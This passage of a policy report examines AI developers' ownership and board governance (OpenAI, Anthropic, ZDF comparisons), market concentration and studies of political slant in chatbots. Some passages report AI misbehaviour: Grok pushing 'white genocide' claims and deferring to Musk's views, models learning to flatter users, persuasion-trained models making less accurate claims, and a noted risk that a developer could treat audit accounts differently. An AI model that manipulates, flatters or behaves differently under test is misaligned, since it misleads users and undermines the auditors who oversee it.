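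The worker directors held only a third of the seats, so they could not outvote the shareholders' representatives. They may have gained influence by bargaining over investment, or by building trust between managers and staff. The study is good evidence that a minority on the board need not drive investment away, and some evidence that it can change what a company does. But the companies were mostly small, and the study did not measure what they sold or how safe their products were.

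### Councils at public broadcasters

Germany's public broadcasters have no shareholders. Governments, political parties, churches, unions, business associations and other groups send members to the councils that supervise the broadcasters. At ZDF, a national television broadcaster, the Television Council sets programme guidelines and elects the director general. A smaller Administrative Council supervises the budget and votes on some senior appointments.

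In 2009, ZDF's director general wanted to renew the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. Conservative politicians on the Administrative Council opposed it. Seven of the 14 members voted for Brender, two short of the three-fifths majority he needed, and he had to leave.

Two German states, Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg, challenged the treaty that governed ZDF, and in March 2014 they won most of their case. Broadcasting freedom requires diversity in a public broadcaster's institutions and a strict limit on members with links to the state, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Applications for judicial review filed against the ZDF State Treaty* (2014). The judges set the limit at one third. The European Audiovisual Observatory puts the state-linked share before the ruling at about 44 percent of the Television Council and 43 percent of the Administrative Council, enough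 to block important decisions. The arithmetic for the Administrative Council, where six of the 14 members represented governments, is:

Votes needed: 3/5 × 14 = 8.4, so nine

Votes without the government members: 14 − 6 = eight

The states agreed a new treaty in 2015 that reduced the Administrative Council to 12 members, four of them from state governments. A three-fifths majority now requires eight votes, so the other eight members can reach it without the state representatives.

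The Federal Constitutional Court also barred governments from having a controlling influence over who fills the remaining seats. Without that rule, a government could give a seat meant for a charity or a sports association to a political ally. The rule does not prevent members from taking sides once appointed. ZDF's councillors have long met in informal "circles of friends", one close to the Christian Democrats and the other to the Social Democrats, to agree on positions before a vote. Judge Andreas Paulus dissented from part of the ruling because he wanted the councils to be almost free of state representatives.

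The Brender vote shows that council members could remove a senior editor, and the new limits make it harder for governments to do that alone. To find out whether ZDF's programmes became more varied, researchers would have to compare its coverage before and after 2015, as they did for Vincent Bolloré's channels. State parliaments still decide how broadcasters are organised. In July 2025 the court rejected a complaint by rbb, the broadcaster for Berlin and Brandenburg, about new rules on its structure and regional programming (Ukrow, 2025, *Constitutional complaint against new rbb state treaty rejected*).

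### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board formally had more power than any German council. It controlled the business completely, and no investor could vote on its decisions. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By 22 November, OpenAI had announced his return, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

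The staff were the most immediate obstacle. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Whatever their loyalty to Altman, many had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis had put at risk a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the signatories had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

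The threat was credible because Microsoft could have continued the work with OpenAI's former staff. Microsoft had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud.

The board also depended on managers for information. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever and Murati then signed the staff letter, so the remaining directors lost the two executives best able to support their account. The directors had given the public almost no details, which left employees and investors with little reason to take their side.

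In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode is strong evidence that a board can fail to remove a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep, but weaker evidence about whether a board could delay a dangerous model, because a delay would not require dismissing anyone.

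### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both have legal powers to protect charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October, the two officials allowed a restructuring on several conditions:

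- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.
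- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions address some of the board's weaknesses in 2023. The committee can stop a release without dismissing anyone, which is less likely to provoke a staff revolt. Kolter can learn about a plan from the board's discussions without waiting for an executive to tell him.

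But when the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The same people could approve a commercial plan as company directors and then have to judge it on behalf of the foundation. Two foundation directors who weren't on the company's board would make an objection more likely, though they could not win a vote by themselves.

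The nonprofit kept control in 2025 largely because public officials could object to the restructuring. Unlike the directors in 2023, the officials did not need OpenAI's employees to stay or Microsoft to keep supplying computing power. But outside enforcement is slow, and an attorney general's office is better equipped to stop a change in governance than to decide whether a new model is safe.

### Who controls Anthropic's trust

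Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through a special Class T share. It has up to five trustees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. This prevents investors from filling the trust with their own candidates, but it also means that no outsider can replace trustees who have grown too close to management.

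The trust could at first elect one of five directors and was originally meant to elect three later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of seven. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees first formed a majority in April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

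The trust lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned. This left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong. For about five months, the trust's directors could not outvote Amodei and the other shareholder-elected directors, although the trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

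The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it would need a majority of the board to do so, and that it could replace its own directors if they refused. The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). But Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trustees could then ask their directors to intervene.

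A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is better protected against outside investors than against the people who run the company. Management and staff also acted together to defeat OpenAI's board.

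The balance would shift if most of the founders left. If the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the founders' share and the employees' voting shares then disappear. The Standard reports that board members would also start serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be in charge from then on.

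So far, the trust's visible work has been choosing directors. Besides Narasimhan, they include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. All three are experienced executives, but none made his career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. No public dispute has shown whether the trust could prevail against the founders.

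If Anthropic's directors wanted to slow the company down, it would still have large bills to pay. It has promised about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could therefore afford to delay a single model, but stopping growth for several years would mean renegotiating its contracts or finding much more money. Directors have more influence if they vote on such contracts before the company signs them than if they try to slow development afterwards.

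### Minority seats for workers and the public

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed reserving board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. On a board of nine, these three would hold a third of the seats, the same share as the German worker directors. They could question managers and seek allies, but could not stop anything the other six agreed on.

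A voting rule could give the reserved directors more power. Suppose a law required seven of the nine directors to approve the release of a model above a certain level of risk. The other six would need the vote of at least one of the three reserved directors. Together, the three would have a veto over this important decision without controlling the rest of the business. But managers could still decide how to classify a model's risk, unless the law gave that job to someone else.

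The case for a union representative depends partly on what AI workers want. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees sided with the chief executive against the directors who were supposed to represent the public. Employees who own shares in a fast-growing developer may oppose a costly delay, but they may also know about dangers that managers have not reported to the board. A representative from an outside union would depend less on the share price but would need a reliable way to hear from staff.

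The safety specialist would need similar access. A right to attend meetings is useful only if important information reaches them, so the specialist would also need staff who could examine test results and speak to engineers directly. The law could protect employees who give the specialist information, and prevent managers from replacing the specialist after an unwelcome report.

None of this evidence shows that minority directors would make an AI system express more varied views. A public-interest director could ask for tests of how a model handles political questions, but managers would still choose the training data and write its instructions. If each major party also had a seat, ZDF's circles of friends suggest that directors might spend their time on agreements between the parties, and that few would defend views outside those parties.

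### A public bloc with half the votes

Senator Bernie Sanders's public fund would have half the votes, so the rule for breaking ties matters a great deal. German companies with more than 2,000 employees generally give workers half the seats on the supervisory board. But the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose without the workers' consent, has a second vote in a tie, so workers have less power than shareholders. If a developer's charter let its chief executive break ties, as Anthropic's did before its IPO, managers could similarly defeat a public bloc whenever the private directors stayed united. A law meant to split power equally would have to override such clauses.

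A bloc with half the seats also needs only one more vote for a majority. At Volkswagen, workers hold ten of the 20 supervisory board seats, and the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder, appoints two more directors. Together they can outvote the other shareholders' representatives. A special law requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the workers can block either even without the state. If a public fund held half the seats at an AI developer, an employee director or one friendly investor could likewise give it a majority.

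The fund's directors would be harder to ignore than OpenAI's old board, because employees would have fewer places to go. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could have moved to Microsoft, which the board didn't control. Under the Sanders bill, the same fund would own half of every large American AI company, so staff could escape it only by joining a smaller company, moving abroad or leaving the industry. That would help the fund enforce a safety rule that employees disliked, but it would also make it harder for them to resist if the directors demanded something dangerous.

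Sanders's fund would exceed the one-third limit that German broadcasting law places on state influence to protect diversity, and politicians would select every member of the commission that chooses its directors. The commissioners' fixed terms and mixed party membership would give them some independence, but not enough to meet the German standard. If lawmakers wanted a public bloc to check private owners without influencing AI output about politics, they could limit its votes to matters such as safety tests and security, and let independent groups choose some of its directors.

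## How does an AI developer differ from a broadcaster or newspaper?

Most of the evidence on ownership and viewpoints comes from newspapers and broadcasters. An AI developer has different costs, often reaches people through other companies' products, and gives each user a private answer. Some of these differences weaken the case for ownership rules and others strengthen it. The same difference often affects viewpoint diversity in one way and dispersed control in another.

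### When one company is cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more. If *C* is the cost of supplying a quantity *Q*, the condition is:

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Suppose a developer spends *F* on training a model and then *c* on each answer, so that the total cost of *Q* answers is *C*(*Q*) = *F* + *cQ*. Two companies that share the customers must each pay for training, so together they spend *F* more than a single company would, however many answers people want. Newspapers have similar costs, because a paper must pay its reporters before it sells a single copy, yet hundreds of American towns had more than one daily in 1924. In practice, the number of companies that can survive depends partly on how large *F* is compared with what customers will spend.

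In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that AI tends towards control by a few companies. Training requires a lot of computing power, as well as data that developers must often buy, clean and label. The developer of the first successful product also collects users' questions and reactions, which can help it improve the product and attract more users. Narechania and Sitaraman expect that in some fields only one or a few models will survive for each type of use, such as generating text or images.

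Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a developer can adapt the same model to edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, which spreads the cost of training over many markets. Local newspapers could not spread their costs this way, because a report on one town's council was of little use in the next town. That left room for a separate paper there, whereas a single model can serve both towns and most of the world.

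If AI is a natural monopoly, splitting up a developer would raise costs and give the parts a reason to merge again, as several of the regional Bell telephone companies did. Vipra and Korinek (2023) acknowledged in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of their study, that a single producer would avoid duplicate training costs but have considerable market power. They suggested that governments might have to regulate the most advanced developers like public utilities. That could protect customers from high prices and poor service, but it would leave very few companies in control.

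Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to answer users' questions and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one company could serve all the customers for $6 billion, and two could do it for $7 billion. If total revenue were $10 billion, five companies could share the market and still break even:

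5 × $1 billion + $5 billion = $10 billion

This calculation leaves out the large cost of research. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier developers' losses mainly to spending on research, development and growth. A company has to pay for research however many customers it has, so research belongs in *F* too. If training and research together cost $5 billion, the same market could support only one company.

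The cost of training also keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled each year over 15 years. At that rate, a $1 billion cost would become about $9 billion in two years. The market will support fewer companies unless revenue from customers, minus the cost of answering their queries, grows as quickly.

So far, the market has become less concentrated than some economists expected. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding, though few people could have raised the money as quickly as he did.

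### How competitors catch up

Goldstein and Salib accept that only about four companies compete to build the very best model. Their main argument is that others can build one nearly as good about six months later for far less money. They cite research from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, which found that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. But that would make a $1 billion model only about 40 percent cheaper after six months:

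$1 billion × 0.5^(6/8) ≈ $595 million

Most of the saving has to come from accepting a slightly worse model. A model's error falls slowly as its developer uses more computing power, following a power law. Suppose the exponent is −0.05, close to an early estimate for language models. A developer that used a tenth of the computing power would then have an error only 12 percent higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). Together, the two savings would reduce the cost from $1 billion to about $60 million. A model with a slightly higher average error can still do much worse on the hardest tasks.

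Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in 2024. GPT-4, a less capable model, had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib respond that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 excludes research too, and that other companies can now use DeepSeek's published methods.

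Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, as the developers of Alpaca, an early open model, did. This saves money, but the new model may pick up the stronger one's viewpoints along with its abilities. A separately owned company might therefore add competition but little new perspective. The company's progress could also slow if the leading developer restricted access to the stronger model.

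Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having more users gives a developer a lasting advantage. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This depends more on good problems and ways to check the answers than on conversations with customers. Training too heavily on what users like can even make a model worse, for example by teaching it to flatter them.

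This argument is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Computers cannot check an explanation of immigration policy in the same way, so users' reactions may remain valuable for the answers that matter most to viewpoint diversity.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, an ownership cap would be easier to sustain, because the market could support several developers. It would also be less necessary, because newcomers would already limit what the leaders could charge. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market for models alone for now, partly because the prospect of temporary high profits encourages companies to innovate.

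But low prices do not guarantee dispersed control. Goldstein and Salib say their argument does not settle where other kinds of power will lie, and they describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the world economy. Competition has cut the companies' profit margins to around 1 percent, yet they are still "immensely powerful". Their four boards could decide how a large part of the economy worked, even though customers would be safe from monopoly prices.

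Goldstein and Salib also leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and agree that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Amazon had more than 30 percent of the cloud market, with Microsoft second at around 20 percent. The case for separating models from cloud computing rests on developers' dependence on a few suppliers, so competition among models does little to answer it.

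### A lag of four months

Open-weight models can disperse control without changing who owns the leading developers, because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and around 7 points.

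How far open models lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks driving the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue.

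Four months should matter very little for viewpoint diversity, because a model does not need the latest mathematical abilities to explain the arguments about abortion or taxation. A church, a trade union or a newspaper could download an open model and adapt it to its own outlook at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Persuading people to use it would be harder. A new chatbot mainly needs to win users from products they already have, whereas a newspaper in 1924 needed a printing press and a distribution network.

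A four-month lead matters more for control. If a new model found security flaws that no other model could, its developer might be able to attack or protect computer systems in ways competitors couldn't match until they caught up. The lead could also grow if the developer used the model to speed up its own research. Epoch AI's estimate may understate the lead, because it compares models that outsiders can test. If a closed developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that appeared four months after the release would be seven months behind.

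Open models offer one protection that does not depend on being first. A business that rents a closed model can suddenly lose access to it, but one with its own copy of an open model can keep using it even if the developer gets a new owner. The business still needs somewhere to run the copy, though, and Narechania and Sitaraman point out that serving very large numbers of people may require one of the same few cloud companies.

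Open models therefore weaken the argument that viewpoint diversity requires ownership rules, since groups with different views can already adapt a capable model. They do less to disperse control over the most powerful systems, because people who use open models get new abilities later and may still depend on a cloud company.

### One model behind many names

A reader can usually find out who owns a newspaper, but the name on an AI product may reveal much less about where its answers come from. Narechania and Sitaraman describe three ways to build such a product. A developer can use its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Another company can rent a developer's model and put its own name on the product, or it can build on an open model. A customer-service assistant, a study aid and a legal research tool might look unrelated but all depend on one developer.

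Counting brands can therefore make a market look far more diverse than it is. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, which gave OpenAI 39 percent of the market and Microsoft 30 percent. Microsoft's products also ran on GPT-4. These two companies' contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, depends on whether one counts companies or models:

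Counted as two companies: 39² + 30² = 2,421

Counted as one model: 69² = 4,761

A regulator that counted companies would have seen Microsoft and OpenAI as two large competitors, even though products built on one family of models accounted for 69 percent of spending. A flaw in those models could have affected both companies' customers because, as Narechania and Sitaraman note, a flaw in a model can pass to every product built on it.

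Newspapers faced a version of this problem when they printed the same Associated Press reports. But readers could often see the agency's name on a story, and each paper added its own reporting and editorials. Companies that rent a model can also give it their own documents and instructions, so two products with the same model may differ in tone, sources and which subjects are off limits.

One brand can also contain several models. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "router" that sends each question to whichever model suits it best. Several contributors work for Martian, which develops this technology, so they have an interest in promoting it. A router could let someone receive answers from ten developers through one website, but whoever ran it could decide which developers' answers people saw.

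An ownership cap based on brands would miss much of this. To measure how dispersed control is, a regulator would need to know who can change or withdraw the model behind each product. To measure viewpoint diversity, it would also need to know how much each seller had changed the model's answers. Even a correct count of independent models would not establish that viewpoints were diverse, since models with different owners may give similar answers.

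### Private answers that can change overnight

Everyone who watches a television channel at the same time sees the same programme. Rivals can record it, viewers can complain about it, and researchers can measure its slant years later. The studies of Sinclair's stations and Vincent Bolloré's channels depended on such records. A chatbot's answer usually reaches only one person. It varies with the wording of the question and may depend on the user's earlier conversations. Two people who ask about the same election could receive different accounts and never find out.

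A developer can also change its chatbot much faster than an owner can change a newsroom. Bolloré needed presenters who would invite different guests, and many presenters left after he took over. An AI developer can change the written instructions its model receives before every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to Grok's instructions early the same day.

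People noticed the change within hours, largely because Grok posts many of its replies publicly on the social network X. The same change in private conversations would have been harder to recognise as a pattern. A subtler change, such as an instruction to leave out one argument about South Africa, might have gone unnoticed because no single reply would have looked strange.

Some traditional forms of media regulation are difficult to apply to chatbots. French regulators can count how many minutes each political party receives on a channel. For a chatbot, they would have to decide which of millions of conversations to count, and reading them would invade users' privacy. A one-sided answer may also be what the user wanted, for example if they asked only for the case against a policy.

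In one respect, however, a chatbot is easier to examine than a newspaper. Nobody can make a newspaper write about a subject it has ignored, but an auditor can put the same question to a chatbot thousands of times. Suppose half of its answers about a company mention a certain scandal, and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 45 percent. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change), the auditor needs this many answers before the change, and as many after it:

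7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The constant 7.84 comes from the two statistical standards. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI charged $1 in late 2024 for about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) generated by its GPT-4o model. At 500 tokens each, all 3,120 answers would have cost about $16.

Such an audit can catch a change that affects everyone who asks that question. It may miss a change aimed at people with certain opinions, unless the auditor creates accounts that realistically imitate them. The auditor also needs a record of answers from before the change, and so has to choose the right questions in advance. The version that a developer rents to businesses may differ from the one in its public app. A developer that recognised the test accounts could also treat them differently.

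Ownership rules are more attractive in one way because private answers are hard to monitor. In the *Metro* case, the U.S. Supreme Court saw an advantage in preferring certain owners because the government did not have to supervise thousands of programmes. Supervising private conversations would be much more intrusive than that. Limiting who can change a model also protects users against changes that auditors never detect.

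But the same privacy makes it harder to tell whether an ownership rule has worked. After a sale, lawmakers could see who held the shares, but they would need years of carefully designed tests to learn whether users were receiving more varied answers. Governments have also traditionally attached ownership conditions to the licences that broadcasters need, but AI developers generally do not need a licence.

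### Who gets news from chatbots

Chatbots were still a minor source of news in 2025. The *Digital News Report 2025*, based on a survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, found that 7 percent of respondents and 15 percent of those under 25 used AI chatbots for news each week. The figures have probably risen since. The institute's separate survey of six countries found that weekly use for news had doubled in a year, from 3 to 6 percent.

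These numbers weaken the case for treating AI developers as if they already had the reach of national broadcasters. But they don't measure all of chatbots' influence. A student who asks for help with an essay on nuclear power, or a voter who wants a tax proposal explained, may receive a political perspective without thinking of it as news. Someone who reads an AI summary above a list of search results may not think of that as using a chatbot.

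The benefit of having several developers also depends on whether people use more than one. Quirke and colleagues say that most people choose a single model for convenience, but they give no figures. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of American teenagers suggests that many use several. It found that 64 percent used chatbots. By product, 59 percent used ChatGPT, 23 percent Gemini, 20 percent Meta AI, 14 percent Microsoft Copilot, 9 percent Character.ai and 3 percent Claude. These add up to 128 percent of teenagers, so the average user had about two:

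128 ÷ 64 = 2

That average could come from most teenagers using two chatbots, or from a minority using many. It also doesn't show how often they compared answers to the same question. Someone who writes essays with ChatGPT and talks to fictional characters on Character.ai uses two products but may get every political explanation from one. Teenagers who used ChatGPT and Copilot may have received answers from OpenAI's models in both.

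### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

A chatbot can respond to a person's particular objections, which a newspaper editorial cannot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this matters in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with an AI model instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and included a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

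Conversations with GPT-4o changed people's opinions roughly 40 percent more than a written message from the same model did. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved opinions by nearly 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. More than a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

Developers' training and instructions greatly affected how persuasive the models were. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 percent, and different instructions by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to participants' personal information made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

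This is strong evidence that a developer could use its model to influence political opinions, though it does not show that any developer has done so. The models were instructed to persuade, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Outside an experiment, people can end the conversation, check the claims or hear the opposite case from someone else. An ordinary chatbot designed to give balanced answers would presumably have a smaller effect.

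Viewpoint diversity is most at risk when most people rely on one developer, because nothing then offsets a slant in its answers. Several independent developers would make it less likely that everyone received the same slant. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that extra training could make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Breaking up the largest developers would prevent one owner from using this ability on most of the public at once, though smaller groups could still use it on the audiences they attract.

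## Do AI systems with different owners give different answers?

AI systems from different companies disagree on some political questions, especially when users press them to pick a side. On many other subjects they give similar answers and even make the same mistakes. Differences between companies' models don't necessarily come from their owners, because engineers, raters and customers also shape the models. The clearest evidence of an owner's influence concerns Elon Musk and xAI's chatbot, Grok.

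### How opinions enter a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. It picks up facts from this text, along with common opinions and ways of framing a subject. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, explains that developers first show the model questions paired with good answers. Next, people rank several answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. AI models can also do some of the ranking.

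The raters need rules about what makes a good political answer, including which questions have a correct answer and which are matters of opinion. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec", and Anthropic calls its version a "constitution". After training, the developer can add written instructions (the system prompt) and filters that block questions or alter answers. Many chatbots also search the web, so their answers depend on the sources they find.

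The times in this table are rough:

| Where opinions enter | A political choice it involves | How fast an owner can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Which websites to include | Months, since it takes a new model |
| Ratings by people or AI models | Whether a balanced answer beats a one-sided one | Weeks or months |
| Written principles | Which questions count as matters of opinion | A day to rewrite, but longer to affect training |
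| System prompt | Whether to distrust the news media | Hours |
| Filters | Which subjects to refuse | Hours or days |
| Web search | Which sources to prefer | Hours or days |

A new owner could rewrite the system prompt on the first day but would inherit everything the model had already learned. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents that xAI updated the prompt for its "Ask Grok" feature repeatedly within one week. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular answer came from the system prompt or from the model's training.

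### The models of 2024

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of models by country of origin, but it is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models it covered. The study asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person. This avoided asking for opinions directly, which tends to produce inconsistent answers.

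American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Part of this gap came from language, since the same model's assessments changed with the language of the question. Later research that Timoneda cites found a similar effect in Google's chatbot, which refused to answer 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English.

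Buyl and colleagues still found differences between models from different regions after averaging results across languages, which suggests that developers' choices also mattered. But Chinese rules on AI content could have caused much of the difference, regardless of who owned the companies.

Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with progressive causes, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, a grouping that does not match the politics of the companies' owners. In China, Baidu's model was closer to Chinese and Russian positions than Alibaba's. Buyl and colleagues suspected that Baidu was aiming at Chinese customers and Alibaba at international ones. If so, the difference was an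 effect of the market, but the study did not try to identify causes.

### Elon Musk and Grok

Musk has publicly complained about some of Grok's answers, and xAI has then changed them. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix that by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a subject on which he has strong views, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In July 2025, xAI also told Grok in its system prompt to assume that some information from the media was biased (Fortune, 2025).

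The *New York Times* measured the effect of such instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. This method, which The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, helps separate the effect of the prompts from that of further training. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. A prompt is quick to change, but its effects are hard to control. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

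That same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". In a report carried by Space Daily, the news agency AFP said it saw Grok consult Musk's posts on whether to colonise Mars.

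Willison found nothing in Grok's system prompt that told it to do this. He guessed that Grok treated Musk's opinions as relevant when a user asked for its own because it had information that it was an xAI product and that Musk owned xAI. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison on 15 July. It added an instruction telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

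If this explanation is correct, an owner who is famous and has published many opinions can influence a model without ordering anyone to change it. Someone who buys a developer could have the same effect by accident, but an investment fund with no known politics probably would not.

Musk's influence is harder to establish in later versions of Grok. Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, scoring answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Both versions agreed with conservative users. This shift to the right fits Musk's public statements, but outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended it. The shift is also easy to miss in averages that count every refusal as a neutral 5,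 which were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3.

### Grokipedia

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. They used a computer classifier to estimate whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. About nine in ten Republicans had a biography that seemed more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of Democrats did.

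The difference depended on how politicians had voted in Congress. On a scale where liberals have negative scores and conservatives have positive ones, Grokipedia's average shift to the right was:

0.067 + 0.227 × (voting score)

Grokipedia moved the biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 to the right by about 0.18, and that of a liberal with a score of −0.5 to the left by about 0.05. It did not move the biography of a politician with a score of about −0.3. Grokipedia mostly exaggerated politicians' positions, with a smaller general shift to the right.

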